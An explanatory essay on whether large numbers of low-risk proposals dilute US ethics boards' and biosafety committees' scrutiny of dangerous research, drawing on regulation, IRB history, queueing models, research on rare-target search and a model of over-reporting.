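# How High Caseloads Affect Review Committees' Scrutiny of Dangerous Research

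## What do research review committees do, and what is the worry about volume?

A research review committee is a local body, usually inside a university or hospital, that must approve certain research before it starts. In the United States, two kinds matter most for research that could injure people. An institutional review board (IRB), or ethics board, protects the people whom researchers study. An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) reviews laboratory work with genetically modified or hazardous biological material to protect laboratory staff, the public and the environment. Both review many low-risk proposals and a few that could do serious harm. The worry about volume is that the low-risk proposals take up time and attention that the dangerous ones need.

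### How an IRB handles a proposal

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) wrote the rules for IRBs. Fifteen other agencies then joined it in adopting a uniform version (AmeriCorps, 2022), which is why it is called the Common Rule. It covers research on human subjects that any of these agencies conducts, funds or otherwise regulates. HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge, and excludes journalism and oral history. A human subject is a living person from whom an investigator obtains information or biological samples through contact, or whose identifiable private information or samples the investigator uses.

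An IRB has at least five members, including a scientist, someone with mainly nonscientific concerns, and someone with no other tie to the institution. Most members also have another job, and the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Institutional Review Boards* (1998) described volunteer contributions as the underpinning of the whole system. The Common Rule requires an institution to give its board enough staff and meeting space, but it doesn't limit how many proposals a member or a meeting may take.

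Suppose a psychologist plans an anonymous questionnaire to find out why hospital nurses sleep badly. The rule exempts surveys like hers, whose respondents can't be identified, from most of its requirements. It also exempts taste tests of ordinary food, most research on normal teaching methods, and brief harmless experiments such as having adults play an online game.

Suppose she also wants a small blood sample from each nurse. No exempt category covers a blood draw, so a reviewer must decide whether the study stays within minimal risk. HHS applies that label when the probability and size of the expected harm or discomfort are no greater than people meet in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. University of Nevada, Reno's *Research Risks* (2026) gives this same example, explaining that taking a little blood from a healthy person for research is no riskier than taking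 it at a check-up. The IRB described in University of Washington's *Minimal Risk* also counts psychological, social, economic and legal risks. For example, asking whether nurses take sleeping pills from the ward could lead to someone losing their job.

A minimal-risk study can go through expedited review if it fits one of the categories HHS publishes, such as modest blood draws from healthy adults. The board's chair, or one or more experienced members the chair picks, then reviews it without the full board. These reviewers can approve the study or require changes, but only the convened board can reject it.

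If the psychologist decides to test an experimental sleeping drug instead, she needs full-board review. A majority of the members must attend, including a nonscientist, and a majority of those present must vote in favor. Before approving the study, they must find that its design keeps risks as low as sound research allows, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits, that the selection of subjects is fair, and that people will give informed consent. They must also check privacy and, where appropriate, safety monitoring. The board can approve the study, require modifications, or disapprove it, and it must give written reasons for a disapproval. University officials may block a study that the board approved, but they may not approve one that it rejected.

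After approving a study, the board must approve any changes in advance and can suspend the study after unexpected serious harm. It must also review active full-board studies at least once a year. HHS tells boards not to consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. An IRB can therefore follow all its rules and still approve a study whose results would be dangerous if misused.

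### How an IBC handles a proposal

IBCs work under guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research. The guidelines cover research with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids, which are DNA or RNA that scientists have joined together or made artificially. According to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, an institution that accepts NIH money for any such research must apply the guidelines to all of it, including projects that NIH does not fund. An institution that ignores them can lose its NIH funding for this research.

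NIH requires each committee to have at least five members with the expertise to judge this work, two of them from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community. The rest are typically faculty and staff. An institution that runs high-containment laboratories must also appoint a biological safety officer, who inspects laboratories and sits on the committee.

Committee members judge a proposal using two scales. Risk groups rate the microbe. Risk Group 1 agents do not cause disease in healthy adults. Risk Group 2 agents cause disease that is rarely serious and often treatable. Risk Group 3 agents cause serious or lethal disease that may be treatable. Risk Group 4 agents cause lethal disease that usually has no treatment or preventive. Biosafety levels rate the precautions, meaning laboratory practices, equipment and building design, from level 1 (least stringent) to level 4.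 The two numbers usually match, but they can differ depending on the experiment. For example, researchers may grow dengue virus, a Risk Group 2 agent, at level 2, but NIH recommends more containment when they inject it into animals.

The guidelines then sort experiments into six classes.

| Class | Example | What must happen |
|---|---|---|
| III-A | Giving a microbe a drug resistance it is not known to acquire naturally, where this could make disease harder to control | The NIH Director and the IBC both approve before the start, after at least 15 days of public comment |
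| III-B | Cloning genes for toxins as potent as botulinum toxin | NIH's Office of Science Policy and the IBC both approve before the start |
| III-C | Transferring genes into human research participants | The IBC at the trial site approves before the start, along with the other responsible authorities |
| III-D | Inserting new DNA into a microbe from Risk Groups 2 to 4 | The IBC approves before the start |
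| III-E | Combining DNA from bacteria that do not cause disease | The researcher notifies the IBC on starting, and the IBC reviews the work afterwards |
| III-F | Growing a bacterium's own DNA in that same bacterium | Nothing; the work is exempt |

Suppose a microbiologist wants to put a light-producing gene into *Salmonella*, a Risk Group 2 bacterium, so that she can watch an infection spread through live mice. For this III-D work, she files a registration that lists the source of the DNA, the inserted sequence, the host, any protein the host will make, and her proposed containment. Under UMass Dartmouth's *IBC Review Procedures*, the chair, the safety officer and another official screen the registration first. They check it for gaps, look at the risk group, the biosafety level and the researcher's training, and decide whether the committee needs to see it.

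She then waits for the committee to meet. The University of New England's *Institutional Biosafety Committee* meets for 90 minutes once a month and asks for submissions 14 days ahead, with later ones held until the next month. At the meeting, members independently assess the containment, the facilities and the people, and they can approve the project or withhold approval until it conforms. Under the University of Montana's *Research and Activity Requiring Review and Approval from the IBC*, a researcher with an approved project sends an update in each of the next two years and applies again in the third, when the full committee reviews the project afresh. A committee's load therefore includes every active project as well as the new ones.

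IBCs have less freedom than IRBs to delegate easy cases. NIH does not currently allow delegated review, in which one or a few members approve work for the committee, according to its *Draft Policy Table of Changes* (2026), which accompanies a proposed replacement for the guidelines. Members also may not settle official business by email, according to NIH's *FAQs About IBC Meetings and Minutes*. Even III-E work can take up meeting time. For example, William & Mary's *Institutional Biosafety Committee* approves it at convened meetings, as it does III-D work.

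### What sends a proposal to a committee

A trigger is the rule that decides which proposals a committee must review. It can be based on a technique, a list of named pathogens, or what might go wrong. In July 2026, the White House switched from a list-based trigger to one based on possible consequences for reviewing the most hazardous biology (Cobb 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). A trigger that is too broad sends many harmless proposals to review along with the dangerous ones.

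The nurses' blood samples are an example from the IRB side. HHS counts drawing blood as an intervention, and an intervention on a living person for research makes that person a human subject. This test doesn't consider danger, which matters only later, when someone chooses the route for review.

The use of recombinant or synthetic DNA triggers IBC review, so combining genes from two harmless soil bacteria can require registration even though the lowest containment level is enough. Universities often widen the requirement. Ohio State University's *Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBC) e-Protocol Guidance* asks for a protocol for all research with such molecules, and the University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) advises researchers who are unsure of their category to register anyway. Registering reduces the researcher's risk of a violation but adds to the committee's workload.

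A wide trigger for review may still be justified, because nobody knows for certain which proposals are dangerous until someone competent has looked, and a narrow trigger would let some dangerous ones through unseen. Critics complain that committees' remits keep growing anyway, which they call mission creep. A body that examined AI models one at a time would also have to choose how much harmless work to review.

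### Three claims inside the worry

Dilution means that dangerous proposals get less scrutiny because reviewers spend their time on low-risk ones. In a 90-minute meeting, ten proposals get an average of nine minutes each, and thirty get three. But the average doesn't show how much time a dangerous proposal gets, since a good chair might pass 29 routine items in half an hour and spend the remaining hour on the thirtieth. Whether committees do this is an empirical question. People who worry about volume also tend to conflate three claims, each of which could be true without the others.

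One worry is that a steady run of harmless proposals turns review into rubber-stamping, meaning approval without enough examination to find a serious fault. A high approval rate would not establish this, because researchers fix problems at the committee's request and then get approved, staff catch errors before the members see them, and expedited reviewers have no power to refuse. Proposals with known faults would provide better evidence. The claim would gain support if busy committees caught fewer planted errors than quiet ones, or if the same committee asked for fewer substantive changes on similar proposals as its load rose. A detection rate that stayed level as the load grew would count against it.

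The claim that high caseloads cause delay is the easiest to test, since offices record when a proposal arrives and when approval goes out. If it is true, waiting times for similar proposals at the same committee should rise with its caseload, after subtracting the days the file sat with the researcher. Some delay has nothing to do with volume. A researcher who misses the deadline for a monthly meeting waits another month even if the agenda is empty. A committee under pressure can keep reading carefully and fall behind, or it can keep up by reading less, so a finding of no delay would not show that reviews are still careful.

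The most important claim for safety is dilution in the strict sense, meaning that dangerous proposals get weaker scrutiny when committees have more low-risk proposals to review. To test it, researchers would identify dangerous proposals by a standard independent of the committee's verdict, then measure the minutes of discussion, questions to the researcher, outside experts consulted and faults found for each. If the claim is true, these measures should fall as the number of low-risk proposals on the same docket rises. A cleaner test would use a rule change that removed many low-risk cases at once, to see whether the dangerous ones then got more attention. The claim fails if dangerous proposals get the same treatment however long the agenda is, even if the committee approves everything else by habit, since it might be spending its time well.

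### Why missed dangers are hard to count

Scrutiny could be measured directly by counting the dangerous proposals that committees approved without noticing the danger. Nobody keeps that count, because a missed danger looks the same in the files as a sound approval. A missed danger comes to light only if it causes harm and somebody traces the harm back to the review.

Accidents that people notice rarely happen often enough to compare committees. Suppose, for illustration, that an institutional biosafety committee (IBC) reviews 300 proposals a year, of which three are dangerous, and overlooks the danger in one in ten of those three. Over a decade it misses about three dangerous proposals, while a committee twice as careless misses about six. If one in ten of these misses leads to an accident that people notice, the expected number of accidents is 0.3 for the better committee and 0.6 for the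 worse one. The better committee then has about a 74% chance of a decade with no such accident, and the worse one about 55%, so a clean record is weak evidence of which committee is more careful.

Committees nonetheless tend to judge themselves by this sort of record. When the HHS Office of Inspector General asked IRB officials why they thought their boards were successful, they almost always pointed to the lack of serious problems or complaints. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, institutions must report significant problems, violations and research-related accidents within 30 days. But an overloaded committee that follows up less will hear of fewer problems, so its record could improve as its scrutiny declines.

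Researchers therefore have to use planted faults, second reviews by independent experts, and the committees' own minutes as substitutes. IRB minutes must record the votes, the reasons for required changes and a summary of disputed issues, but the Common Rule gives only federal inspectors access to them. IBC minutes are easier to get because NIH requires institutions to post them online for every meeting held on or after June 1, 2025. Minutes record what members discussed, so they will not include a danger that no member noticed.

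## How did ethics boards come to review so much minimal-risk research?

Congress set up the US system of ethics review because of abusive medical studies. In the best-known study, at Tuskegee, researchers told poor Black men with syphilis that they had "bad blood" and never offered them penicillin, even after doctors found that it cured the disease. The sociologist Sarah Babb writes in *Regulating Human Research* that outrage over Tuskegee and similar cases led Congress to pass the National Research Act in 1974. The act authorized regulations whose main requirement was that a committee review federally funded research on human subjects.

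The early rules applied only to medical institutions with federal grants, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau, but social research drew federal attention almost at once. *How Talking Became Human Subjects Research* (Schrag, 2009) starts its history of federal regulation of the social sciences in 1965, when Congress held hearings on invasion of privacy. One congressman of the period objected to researchers with federal grants asking citizens about their sex lives and religious views. Major versions of the rules followed in 1966, 1974 and 1981, and the 1991 version became the Common Rule.

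### Rules that list the exceptions

The officials who wrote the American rules listed the kinds of research that are exempt and left everything else under review. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP), which defends academic freedom, criticized this design in *Regulation of Research on Human Subjects* (2013) because governments that respect liberty normally list what they forbid and permit the rest. Germany and the Netherlands, for instance, required ethics review only for clinical medical trials. Under the American rules, researchers who invent a new way of studying people need review unless they can find an exemption.

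The 1991 rule exempted surveys, interviews and observation of public behavior unless the researcher kept records that identified people and a leak could bring them legal trouble or damage their finances, job prospects or reputation. It also exempted the reuse of existing data that were public or that the researcher recorded without identifiers. But according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, boards interpreted the condition about damaging leaks so broadly that few surveys escaped review. *Exemptions and Limited Institutional Review Board Review* explains that reviewers also found the regulations vague and hard to apply, which is one reason some minimal-risk studies went to a convened board.

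Under the usual understanding of the rule, researchers also couldn't declare their own studies exempt. Someone from the IRB had to confirm the exemption, so a sociologist reusing a public dataset still had to file an application and wait. Babb filed one for her own book, which draws on interviews with more than fifty people in and around the IRB world, and her university's IRB staff approved the application.

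Institutions then extended review to work that the government wasn't paying for. To receive federal money for research on people, an institution had to assure the government that all its nonexempt human research met ethical standards, whoever funded it. The AAUP points out that a university could have kept this promise with a separate, lighter system for unfunded projects. Most sent everything to the IRB because they feared lawsuits from research subjects and didn't want to endanger their federal grants.

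According to the Cato Institute, nearly 80% of the projects that the University of Chicago's social science IRB reviewed had private funding, personal funding or none. Most of that board's caseload therefore came from the university's choice about how to keep its promise. The figure can't show that surveys distracted anyone from drug trials, since a social science board presumably reviews few of those. A project without a grant also isn't necessarily harmless.

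### The suspensions of 1998 to 2002

Until the late 1990s, many boards applied these rules loosely. Faculty volunteers ran the boards, usually with one clerical assistant. Babb calls this an era of "approximate compliance" because members took the ethics seriously but often paid little attention to the letter of the regulations.

Two deaths helped bring about stricter federal oversight of ethics boards. In 1996, Nicole Wan died in a University of Rochester study after receiving a lethal dose of the anesthetic lidocaine. In 1999, Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene-therapy trial, and investigators found that nobody had fully informed him of the known risks. According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank that works on science policy, HHS halted or limited federally funded studies at eight leading hospitals and universities from 1998 to 2002, including Duke in 1999 and Johns Hopkins in 2001.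 The institute says inspectors concentrated on procedure, such as whether a board had documented every step of a review, more than on whether the board's ethical judgments were sound.

These scandals were medical, but they also changed how universities treated interviews and questionnaires. Babb argues that this happened without a new rule, because institutions that saw others lose funding adopted the most conservative reading of the existing rules. That reading extended review to unfunded and exempt projects. Schrag dates the boards' growing assertiveness toward the humanities and social sciences to the same years. *Regulating Creativity* (Bledsoe et al., 2007) describes IRB control as having spread by 2007 from medicine to a wide range of social science and, in some cases, to the humanities.

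Babb's best evidence that money drove the change is that federally funded research universities and medical centers quickly hired professional IRB staff, while liberal arts colleges, which had little sponsored research to lose, hired far fewer. This difference fits fear of sanctions, but it isn't conclusive, because medical centers also had far more research to review and would have needed more staff anyway. Research administrators later began to promote a more flexible reading of the rules, and review requirements eased for some sociologists and anthropologists. This supports Babb more directly, because it suggests that institutions had been free to review less.

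### Why an institution gains by reviewing too much

Suppose a university receives $200 million a year in federal research money, and an administrator must decide whether a professor's interviews with retired steelworkers need review. A one-month suspension would hold up about $17 million. If skipping the review raised the chance of such a suspension by one in 100,000, the expected loss would be about $170, probably more than an hour of staff time costs. This invented example illustrates why an administrator might sensibly review interviews that endanger nobody. The professor bears the delay, which doesn't appear in the administrator's budget.

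The administrator also has trouble getting a firm answer from the government. Babb found that the federal oversight office, the Office for Human Research Protections, had 22 employees for more than ten thousand boards. It usually audits a board only after it learns of a problem, and it can issue guidance but not formal precedents. An auditor will ask for records, which the board will have if it reviewed the steelworker interviews but not if it let them through on a phone call.

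Fear of lawsuits probably explains less than fear of losing grants. The National Research Act gives research subjects no right of their own to sue, and Babb reports that lawsuits over IRBs are rare. But administrators can act on a fear of lawsuits without checking how likely lawsuits are. According to *Human subjects protection issues in QUERI implementation research*, unclear guidelines and local worries about liability could lead boards to impose unnecessary standards even on research into getting proven treatments used in ordinary care.

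Caution also spreads between offices. IRB staff became a profession in these years, with shared norms that they call best practices, and Babb describes how accreditation and competition between boards carry those norms across the country. An office can defend a strict template by saying that everyone uses it, but if it reads the rules more loosely, it has to defend its own judgment, perhaps to an inspector who is already investigating a complaint.

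Nobody penalizes a board for reviewing a study unnecessarily. Federal auditors can sanction a board that skips a required review, but the Institute for Progress finds that boards have much weaker incentives to let valuable research proceed quickly. Universities pay for their boards through the overhead in grant budgets, which hides the cost. Researchers who think a review is pointless can complain, but universities usually don't let them take the study to a different board. Regulators also saw a problem, and IRB Advisor's *Is the problem overregulation or one of overinterpretation by IRBs?* reported that a new director of the oversight office had opened a discussion of whether boards read too much into the rules.

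### The Illinois White Paper

In 2005, a University of Illinois committee gave the complaint its lasting name, "mission creep." The committee, chaired by the lawyer C. K. Gunsalus, grew out of a conference on applying human-subjects rules outside biomedicine. Its report became known as the Illinois White Paper. In 2006, Gunsalus and colleagues brought the argument to a wider scientific audience in a *Science* article, "Mission Creep in the IRB World."

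The committee argued that boards both overregulate and underprotect. According to the American Historical Association's (2006) summary, boards spend their energy on low-risk research and often reject proposals unnecessarily, which threatens academic freedom and diverts resources from the risky research that needs oversight. Gunsalus told the University of Illinois News Bureau that boards spend too much time on "form over substance".

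The committee wanted to remove some work, including journalism and oral history, from review entirely. It proposed sorting the remaining proposals by degree of risk, so that boards would not examine all of them equally closely. According to *Combating 'mission creep' in IRB review*, it also requested more specific federal guidance on social and behavioral research and a collection of good practices. HHS eventually removed journalism and oral history from review in the revised Common Rule.

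The committee had much better evidence of overregulation than of underprotection. Scholars could point to particular surveys and interviews that boards had delayed or altered, and many did. When HHS asked for comments on reforming the rules in 2011, it received more than 1,100 responses. The AAUP read 28 of them, mostly from scholarly associations, and found that they very commonly complained that the list of exemptions was far too short. Because the AAUP had picked the fields that complained most, its sample shows what critics objected to but not how often boards overregulated. Still, HHS had acknowledged that some boards tend to overestimate the risks of research.

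To show underprotection, the committee would have needed evidence that boards with many harmless proposals did worse at reviewing dangerous ones. Its first recommendation was to collect data on the scope of the problem, acknowledging that its case was incomplete. Time is limited, so it is reasonable to suspect that reviewing questionnaires leaves less time for drug trials, but only if the same people review both. Babb reports that from about the mid-2000s, when the White Paper appeared, many institutions were moving exemption decisions and much of the preliminary work from faculty volunteers to paid staff. Where that happened, a large number of surveys may have cost the institution money without taking much attention from the members who judged the trials.

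The White Paper drew attention in government, and an HHS advisory committee appointed a group to look into the problem and make recommendations. Five years later, Gunsalus said the discussion had moved forward but solutions were still hard to find.

### The case for looking at low-risk research

Defenders of broad review reply that research can hurt people without touching them. If a sociologist interviews undocumented workers about their employers and someone steals her laptop, the workers could lose their jobs or be deported. Some organizations in the AAUP's sample complained that the federal rules do not protect confidential information well enough.

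The AAUP responds by separating the risk in a study's method from the risk in how the researcher stores the data. It sees no reason to think that board members are especially good at judging data storage, so it recommended exempting research on autonomous adults that consists entirely of surveys, interviews or observation in public places. This is a good argument against having a committee of professors check encryption, but a weaker one for letting the sociologist begin without board review, unless the university has someone who understands data security do the checking instead.

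Studies that use deception are harder for the critics to exempt. A psychologist might tell students that they have failed an intelligence test to see how they react. She can't warn them beforehand without spoiling the experiment, so they can't protect themselves by declining. Someone independent therefore has to judge whether the distress is acceptable. The AAUP's exemption would leave her experiment under review, since it goes beyond asking questions and watching people in public. Critics who would exempt everything labeled minimal risk need to explain who would make that judgment.

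Defenders also argue that early screening catches studies that researchers have misclassified. Researchers describe their own work, and they may overlook its dangers or prefer not to mention them. The Tuskegee researchers concealed a diagnosis and withheld a cure, but a form that described the study as monitoring the health of untreated patients might have sounded mild. A reader who asked why the patients were untreated would have found the problem. The strength of this argument depends on how often screeners find such studies, which an IRB office could measure by counting the proposals that its staff move to a stricter level of review. Even a high count would support a short look by a trained person rather than committee review of every survey.

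The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, noted that problems in social and behavioral research have generally received less media attention than those in clinical trials. A lack of famous scandals in social research therefore doesn't show that it is harmless.

### Where the complaint stands now

Critics today still argue that boards have drifted from their purpose, but they put more weight on delay and cost than the White Paper did. In its case for deregulation, the James G. Martin Center, a think tank that campaigns on higher education, calls the human-subjects rules the most important regulation for science. The Institute for Progress describes a rare-disease study that used only samples already in a biobank. Such a study would normally qualify for exempt or expedited review, but approval took two and a half years because of administrative steps, not serious ethical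 concerns. This single case doesn't show how common such delays are.

The Institute wants boards to compete for studies. It proposes letting federally funded researchers choose any compliant board, including independent boards that charge a fee for each study, and stopping universities from paying for their own boards through grant overhead. Independent boards reviewed 48% of investigational drug research in 2021, up from 25% in 2012. The Institute argues that they may also protect people better, because a university board may see a certain kind of complex trial once a year, while an independent board that reviews hundreds of similar trials learns where they tend to go wrong. By this argument, a high caseload can improve scrutiny if the cases are similar and some are dangerous.

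The proposal would change who reviews a study more than which studies need review. It gives the choice of board to federally funded researchers, so it may do little for the unfunded surveys and interviews that filled the Chicago board's docket. A board that earns a fee for each study also has little reason to tell a researcher that her project doesn't need review.

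## How could low-risk cases weaken the scrutiny of dangerous ones?

Harmless proposals take up reviewers' time and lengthen the queue. They also make dangerous proposals so rare in the caseload that reviewers may stop expecting them or stop paying attention. If almost every proposal goes to review, being under review is little evidence that a proposal is dangerous. But reviewers learn from what they read, so a larger caseload can also make them better at reviewing.

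### Fixed time, more cases

Suppose a committee has 120 minutes for 40 proposals, 2 of which are dangerous and each contain a serious fault. Suppose, for illustration, that members who spend t minutes on a dangerous proposal find its fault with probability 1 - e^(-t/10). Each extra minute then helps, but less than the minute before it. The committee's chance of finding a given fault depends heavily on how it divides its time.

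| How the committee uses its 120 minutes | Minutes for each dangerous proposal | Chance of finding its fault |
|---|---|---|
| Equal time for all 40 | 3 | 26% |
| The chair handles 30 routine proposals outside the meeting, and members divide the time among the other 10 | 12 | 70% |
| The same, but the chair mistakes 10% of dangerous proposals for routine ones and misses their faults | 12 if it reaches the members | 63% |
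| Members recognize the 38 routine proposals and spend 1 minute on each | 41 | 98% |

Delegation helps here even though the chair makes mistakes. Giving every proposal an equal share of scrutiny would work as well only if he misclassified more than six in ten of the dangerous ones.

If the same meeting has 40 more harmless proposals and members give every proposal equal time, each gets a minute and a half, and the chance of finding a given fault drops from 26% to 14%. If members recognize the routine proposals and spend a minute on each, the dangerous ones still get 21 minutes apiece, and the chance is 88%. How much the extra proposals weaken scrutiny therefore depends on whether members can tell the cases apart. Recognition doesn't have to be perfect, but mistakes reduce the chance of finding faults. If the members in the table's last row mistook a dangerous proposal for a routine one a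 tenth of the time and gave it only one minute, their chance of finding a given fault would fall from 98% to about 90%.

The formula leaves out the time members spend reading proposals before the meeting. It also doesn't account for the fact that extra time doesn't always help, since an expert can spot some faults within a minute and others never appear in the paperwork.

### Queues

A committee that refuses to read faster will fall behind instead. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a standard formula for one reviewer who takes cases in order, when cases arrive at random and vary in length:

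waiting time = u/(1 - u) × average handling time

Here u is the share of the reviewer's capacity in use. A reviewer who can handle 40 cases a month takes about three-quarters of a day on each. If 32 cases arrive each month, u is 0.8, and the average case waits 4 × 0.75 = 3 days before the reviewer starts on it. If 38 arrive, u is 0.95, and the wait is 19 × 0.75, or about 14 days. Arrivals have risen by less than a fifth, but the wait has grown almost fivefold because cases come in clumps. With room for only two extra cases a month instead of eight, the reviewer is still working through one busy week when the next comes.

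Committees that meet once a month don't fit this model well. A proposal that arrives at a random time waits about 15 days for the next meeting even if the agenda is almost empty, and longer if there is an early filing deadline. Extra cases add no delay until the agenda is full, and then the leftover proposals wait another month.

The formula also assumes that handling time is fixed, but a committee can shorten it. If members divide 120 minutes equally among proposals, they can review 38 instead of 32 by cutting the time for each from 3.75 minutes to about 3.2. Under the invented formula above, their chance of finding the fault in a dangerous proposal then falls from 31% to 27%, while the office's records show no extra delay.

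A queue can weaken scrutiny by giving people a reason to hurry, though a proposal that waits two weeks can still get a careful reading. Researchers with expiring grants complain to the chair, and the easiest way for the chair to satisfy them is to spend less time on each proposal. The chair could move the dangerous proposals to the front and review them without rushing, but only after somebody has recognized them as dangerous.

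### Rare targets

Reviewers with plenty of time may still miss a danger because they seldom meet one. The main evidence comes from experiments on visual search, in which people look for an object among others. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (*Nature*, 2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had observers look for a tool in cluttered images somewhat like airport x-rays. Observers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. In a further experiment that mixed targets of different frequencies, observers missed 11% of the common ones, 25% of the rarer ones and 52% of the very rare ones.

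Wolfe and colleagues suggested that each correct report that no target is present encourages an observer to stop searching a little sooner next time, until the observer gives up in less time than it usually takes to find a target.

Other psychologists soon questioned whether observers were failing to see the targets. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), had 20 young adults look for a tool among everyday objects. Ten of them couldn't change their answers, and they missed 10% of the tools when half the displays had one and 31% when only 2% did. The other ten could press a key to reverse their previous answer. They missed 4% and 10%, a difference that could be due to chance. Many of the misses seem to have come from people who answered too quickly and noticed the tool a moment later. Later experiments with realistic images of luggage found that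 letting people correct their answers doesn't always remove the effect of rarity.

Fleck and Mitroff also doubted that their results applied to radiology, because their observers took under three seconds per display, while radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. But a test in a working hospital found a similar pattern. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists over nine months, so that about 1% of the scans they read showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Nine months after this phase ended, six of them read all 100 cases, half of them with cancer, in one sitting and missed 12% of the cancers.

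The hospital and the test session differed in more than how common cancer was, because the radiologists in the test session knew that they were in a study and that no patient's care depended on them. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that radiologists should have been more motivated with apparently real patients, which would have led them to miss fewer cancers in the hospital. Their most telling detail is that all six radiologists in the test session found 7 of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed, so those cancers were visible to people who expected to see some.

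Rarity could make people worse at seeing danger or just less willing to report it. Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory, in which sensitivity is how well an observer can tell targets from everything else, and the criterion is how much evidence the observer wants before reporting a target. A smoke alarm with a poor sensor has low sensitivity, while a good alarm set to ignore thin smoke has a strict criterion.

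Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When targets were rare, observers needed much more evidence before reporting one. Their criterion became stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while their ability to tell targets from non-targets didn't change consistently. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can mean that journals rejected small studies with dull results. Caruso and colleagues think that real differences between the experiments explain most of this pattern, and that unpublished results are unlikely to overturn the finding.

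Not every experiment finds the effect. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (2013) found no rise in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy. But people can miss most targets that are extremely rare. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of the forbidden items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), the study behind these figures, found that detection rose with the logarithm of an item's frequency. This could matter for a biosafety committee because, even if 1% of its proposals are dangerous, any particular kind of danger may appear only once a decade.

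### Do the search experiments apply to reading proposals?

The people in these experiments looked at pictures, so applying the results to proposals takes some guesswork. In the worked example, 2 of the committee's 40 proposals are dangerous, and that 5% rate is within the range that most of the experiments covered. Like the radiologists, the committee's members are experts who nearly always find nothing wrong.

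But reviewing a proposal differs from searching a picture for a gun. The researcher has described the work on a form, often with a risk group and a proposed biosafety level, so the danger may already be labeled. Members spend minutes on a proposal and can change their minds when a colleague objects. They need the most help with proposals that look routine and carry no such label.

Committees also get much less feedback than participants in laboratory experiments. Caruso and colleagues found a stronger shift in experiments where observers learned after every answer whether they were right, since most of the feedback confirmed that nothing was there. A committee seldom learns that it missed something, so laboratory results may overstate the effect on committees.

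Without feedback, the error can reverse. In some experiments, people who sorted items into categories without correction began to count milder cases as members of a category once clear cases became rare. Caruso and colleagues report, however, that search tasks don't reliably show this reversal. A board that rarely sees a dangerous study might similarly start treating an awkward interview question as a serious risk, which would look like the overregulation that the Illinois White Paper criticized.

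Psychologists have tried several remedies for people's tendency to miss rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tested seven, including making people slow down and having two people search together. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also raised false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports more success with planted test targets, but mainly for the kinds of target that were planted. A committee that tested its members with fake proposals about drug-resistant bacteria might therefore improve only at spotting drug resistance.

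An easier remedy is to change the question people are asked. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* reports three experiments, with about 40 adults each, in which people picked out the item most like a target in every display, whether or not the display contained one. This sharply reduced the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. A committee could copy the method by having a member name the most dangerous feature of each proposal, including the harmless ones. This would take some time on every routine case, so it would suit a committee that had already moved most of those cases elsewhere.

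### Habit

Rubber-stamping is easy to confuse with the rare-target effect, but a reviewer who approves by habit has stopped reading properly, while one affected by rarity may read every page and still want stronger evidence of danger. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays. They concluded that mind wandering accounts for most misses when targets are rare. This doesn't fit easily with the combined results of Caruso and colleagues. Mind wandering should make people worse at telling targets from clutter, and Caruso and colleagues found no consistent loss of that ability. Both findings could be right for different tasks, since people's minds probably wander more during dull ones.

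Approving harmless proposals by habit is mostly fine and may save time. The habit becomes dangerous when it leads members to approve a hazardous proposal as readily as the thirty-eight harmless ones before it. A chair can reduce that risk by putting hazardous work first on the agenda. Members can also reduce it by writing down their concerns before the meeting, so that they form a view before they hear everyone else agree.

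### Crying wolf

Low-risk cases can also make a warning meaningless. The economist Előd Takáts worked out how this happens with money laundering. US banks must send the government a suspicious activity report when they suspect a customer of moving illegal money, and the government uses the reports to choose whom to investigate. It fines banks for failing to report transactions that turn out to be laundering, but not for reporting innocent customers.

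*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) models a bank that pays to monitor a transaction and gets a high or low signal. The signal is usually high for money laundering and low for honest business, but it can be wrong. The bank then decides whether to report the transaction to the government, but it can't indicate how strong its suspicion is.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 100 of every 1,000 transactions are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. The signal is then high for 90 launderers and 90 honest customers. If the bank reports only those, half of its 180 reports are about real laundering. If the government finds the truth about 41% of the reported transactions and 1% of the others, it catches about 37 of the 100 launderers.

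If the bank reports all 1,000 transactions, only a tenth of the reports are about laundering. In the model, the government puts effort into each report in proportion to the chance that it will find something, so it now finds the truth about roughly 8% of them and catches 8 launderers. That is about a fifth as many as it caught before, even though it has five times as many reports.

High fines can push a bank to report every transaction. Suppose it costs $10 to monitor a transaction and $100 to file a report. When the signal is low, the chance that the transaction is laundering and the government finds out is about 1 in 8,200. With a fine above $820,000, filing is cheaper than taking that risk, so the bank reports everything. With a fine below about $31,000, the bank does better not to monitor at all. Only a fine between the two makes it monitor and report selectively. In the journal version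 (2011), Takáts sums up his result as "more reports can mean less information". He recommends lower fines, along with a fee for each report, so that a bank has some reason not to file.

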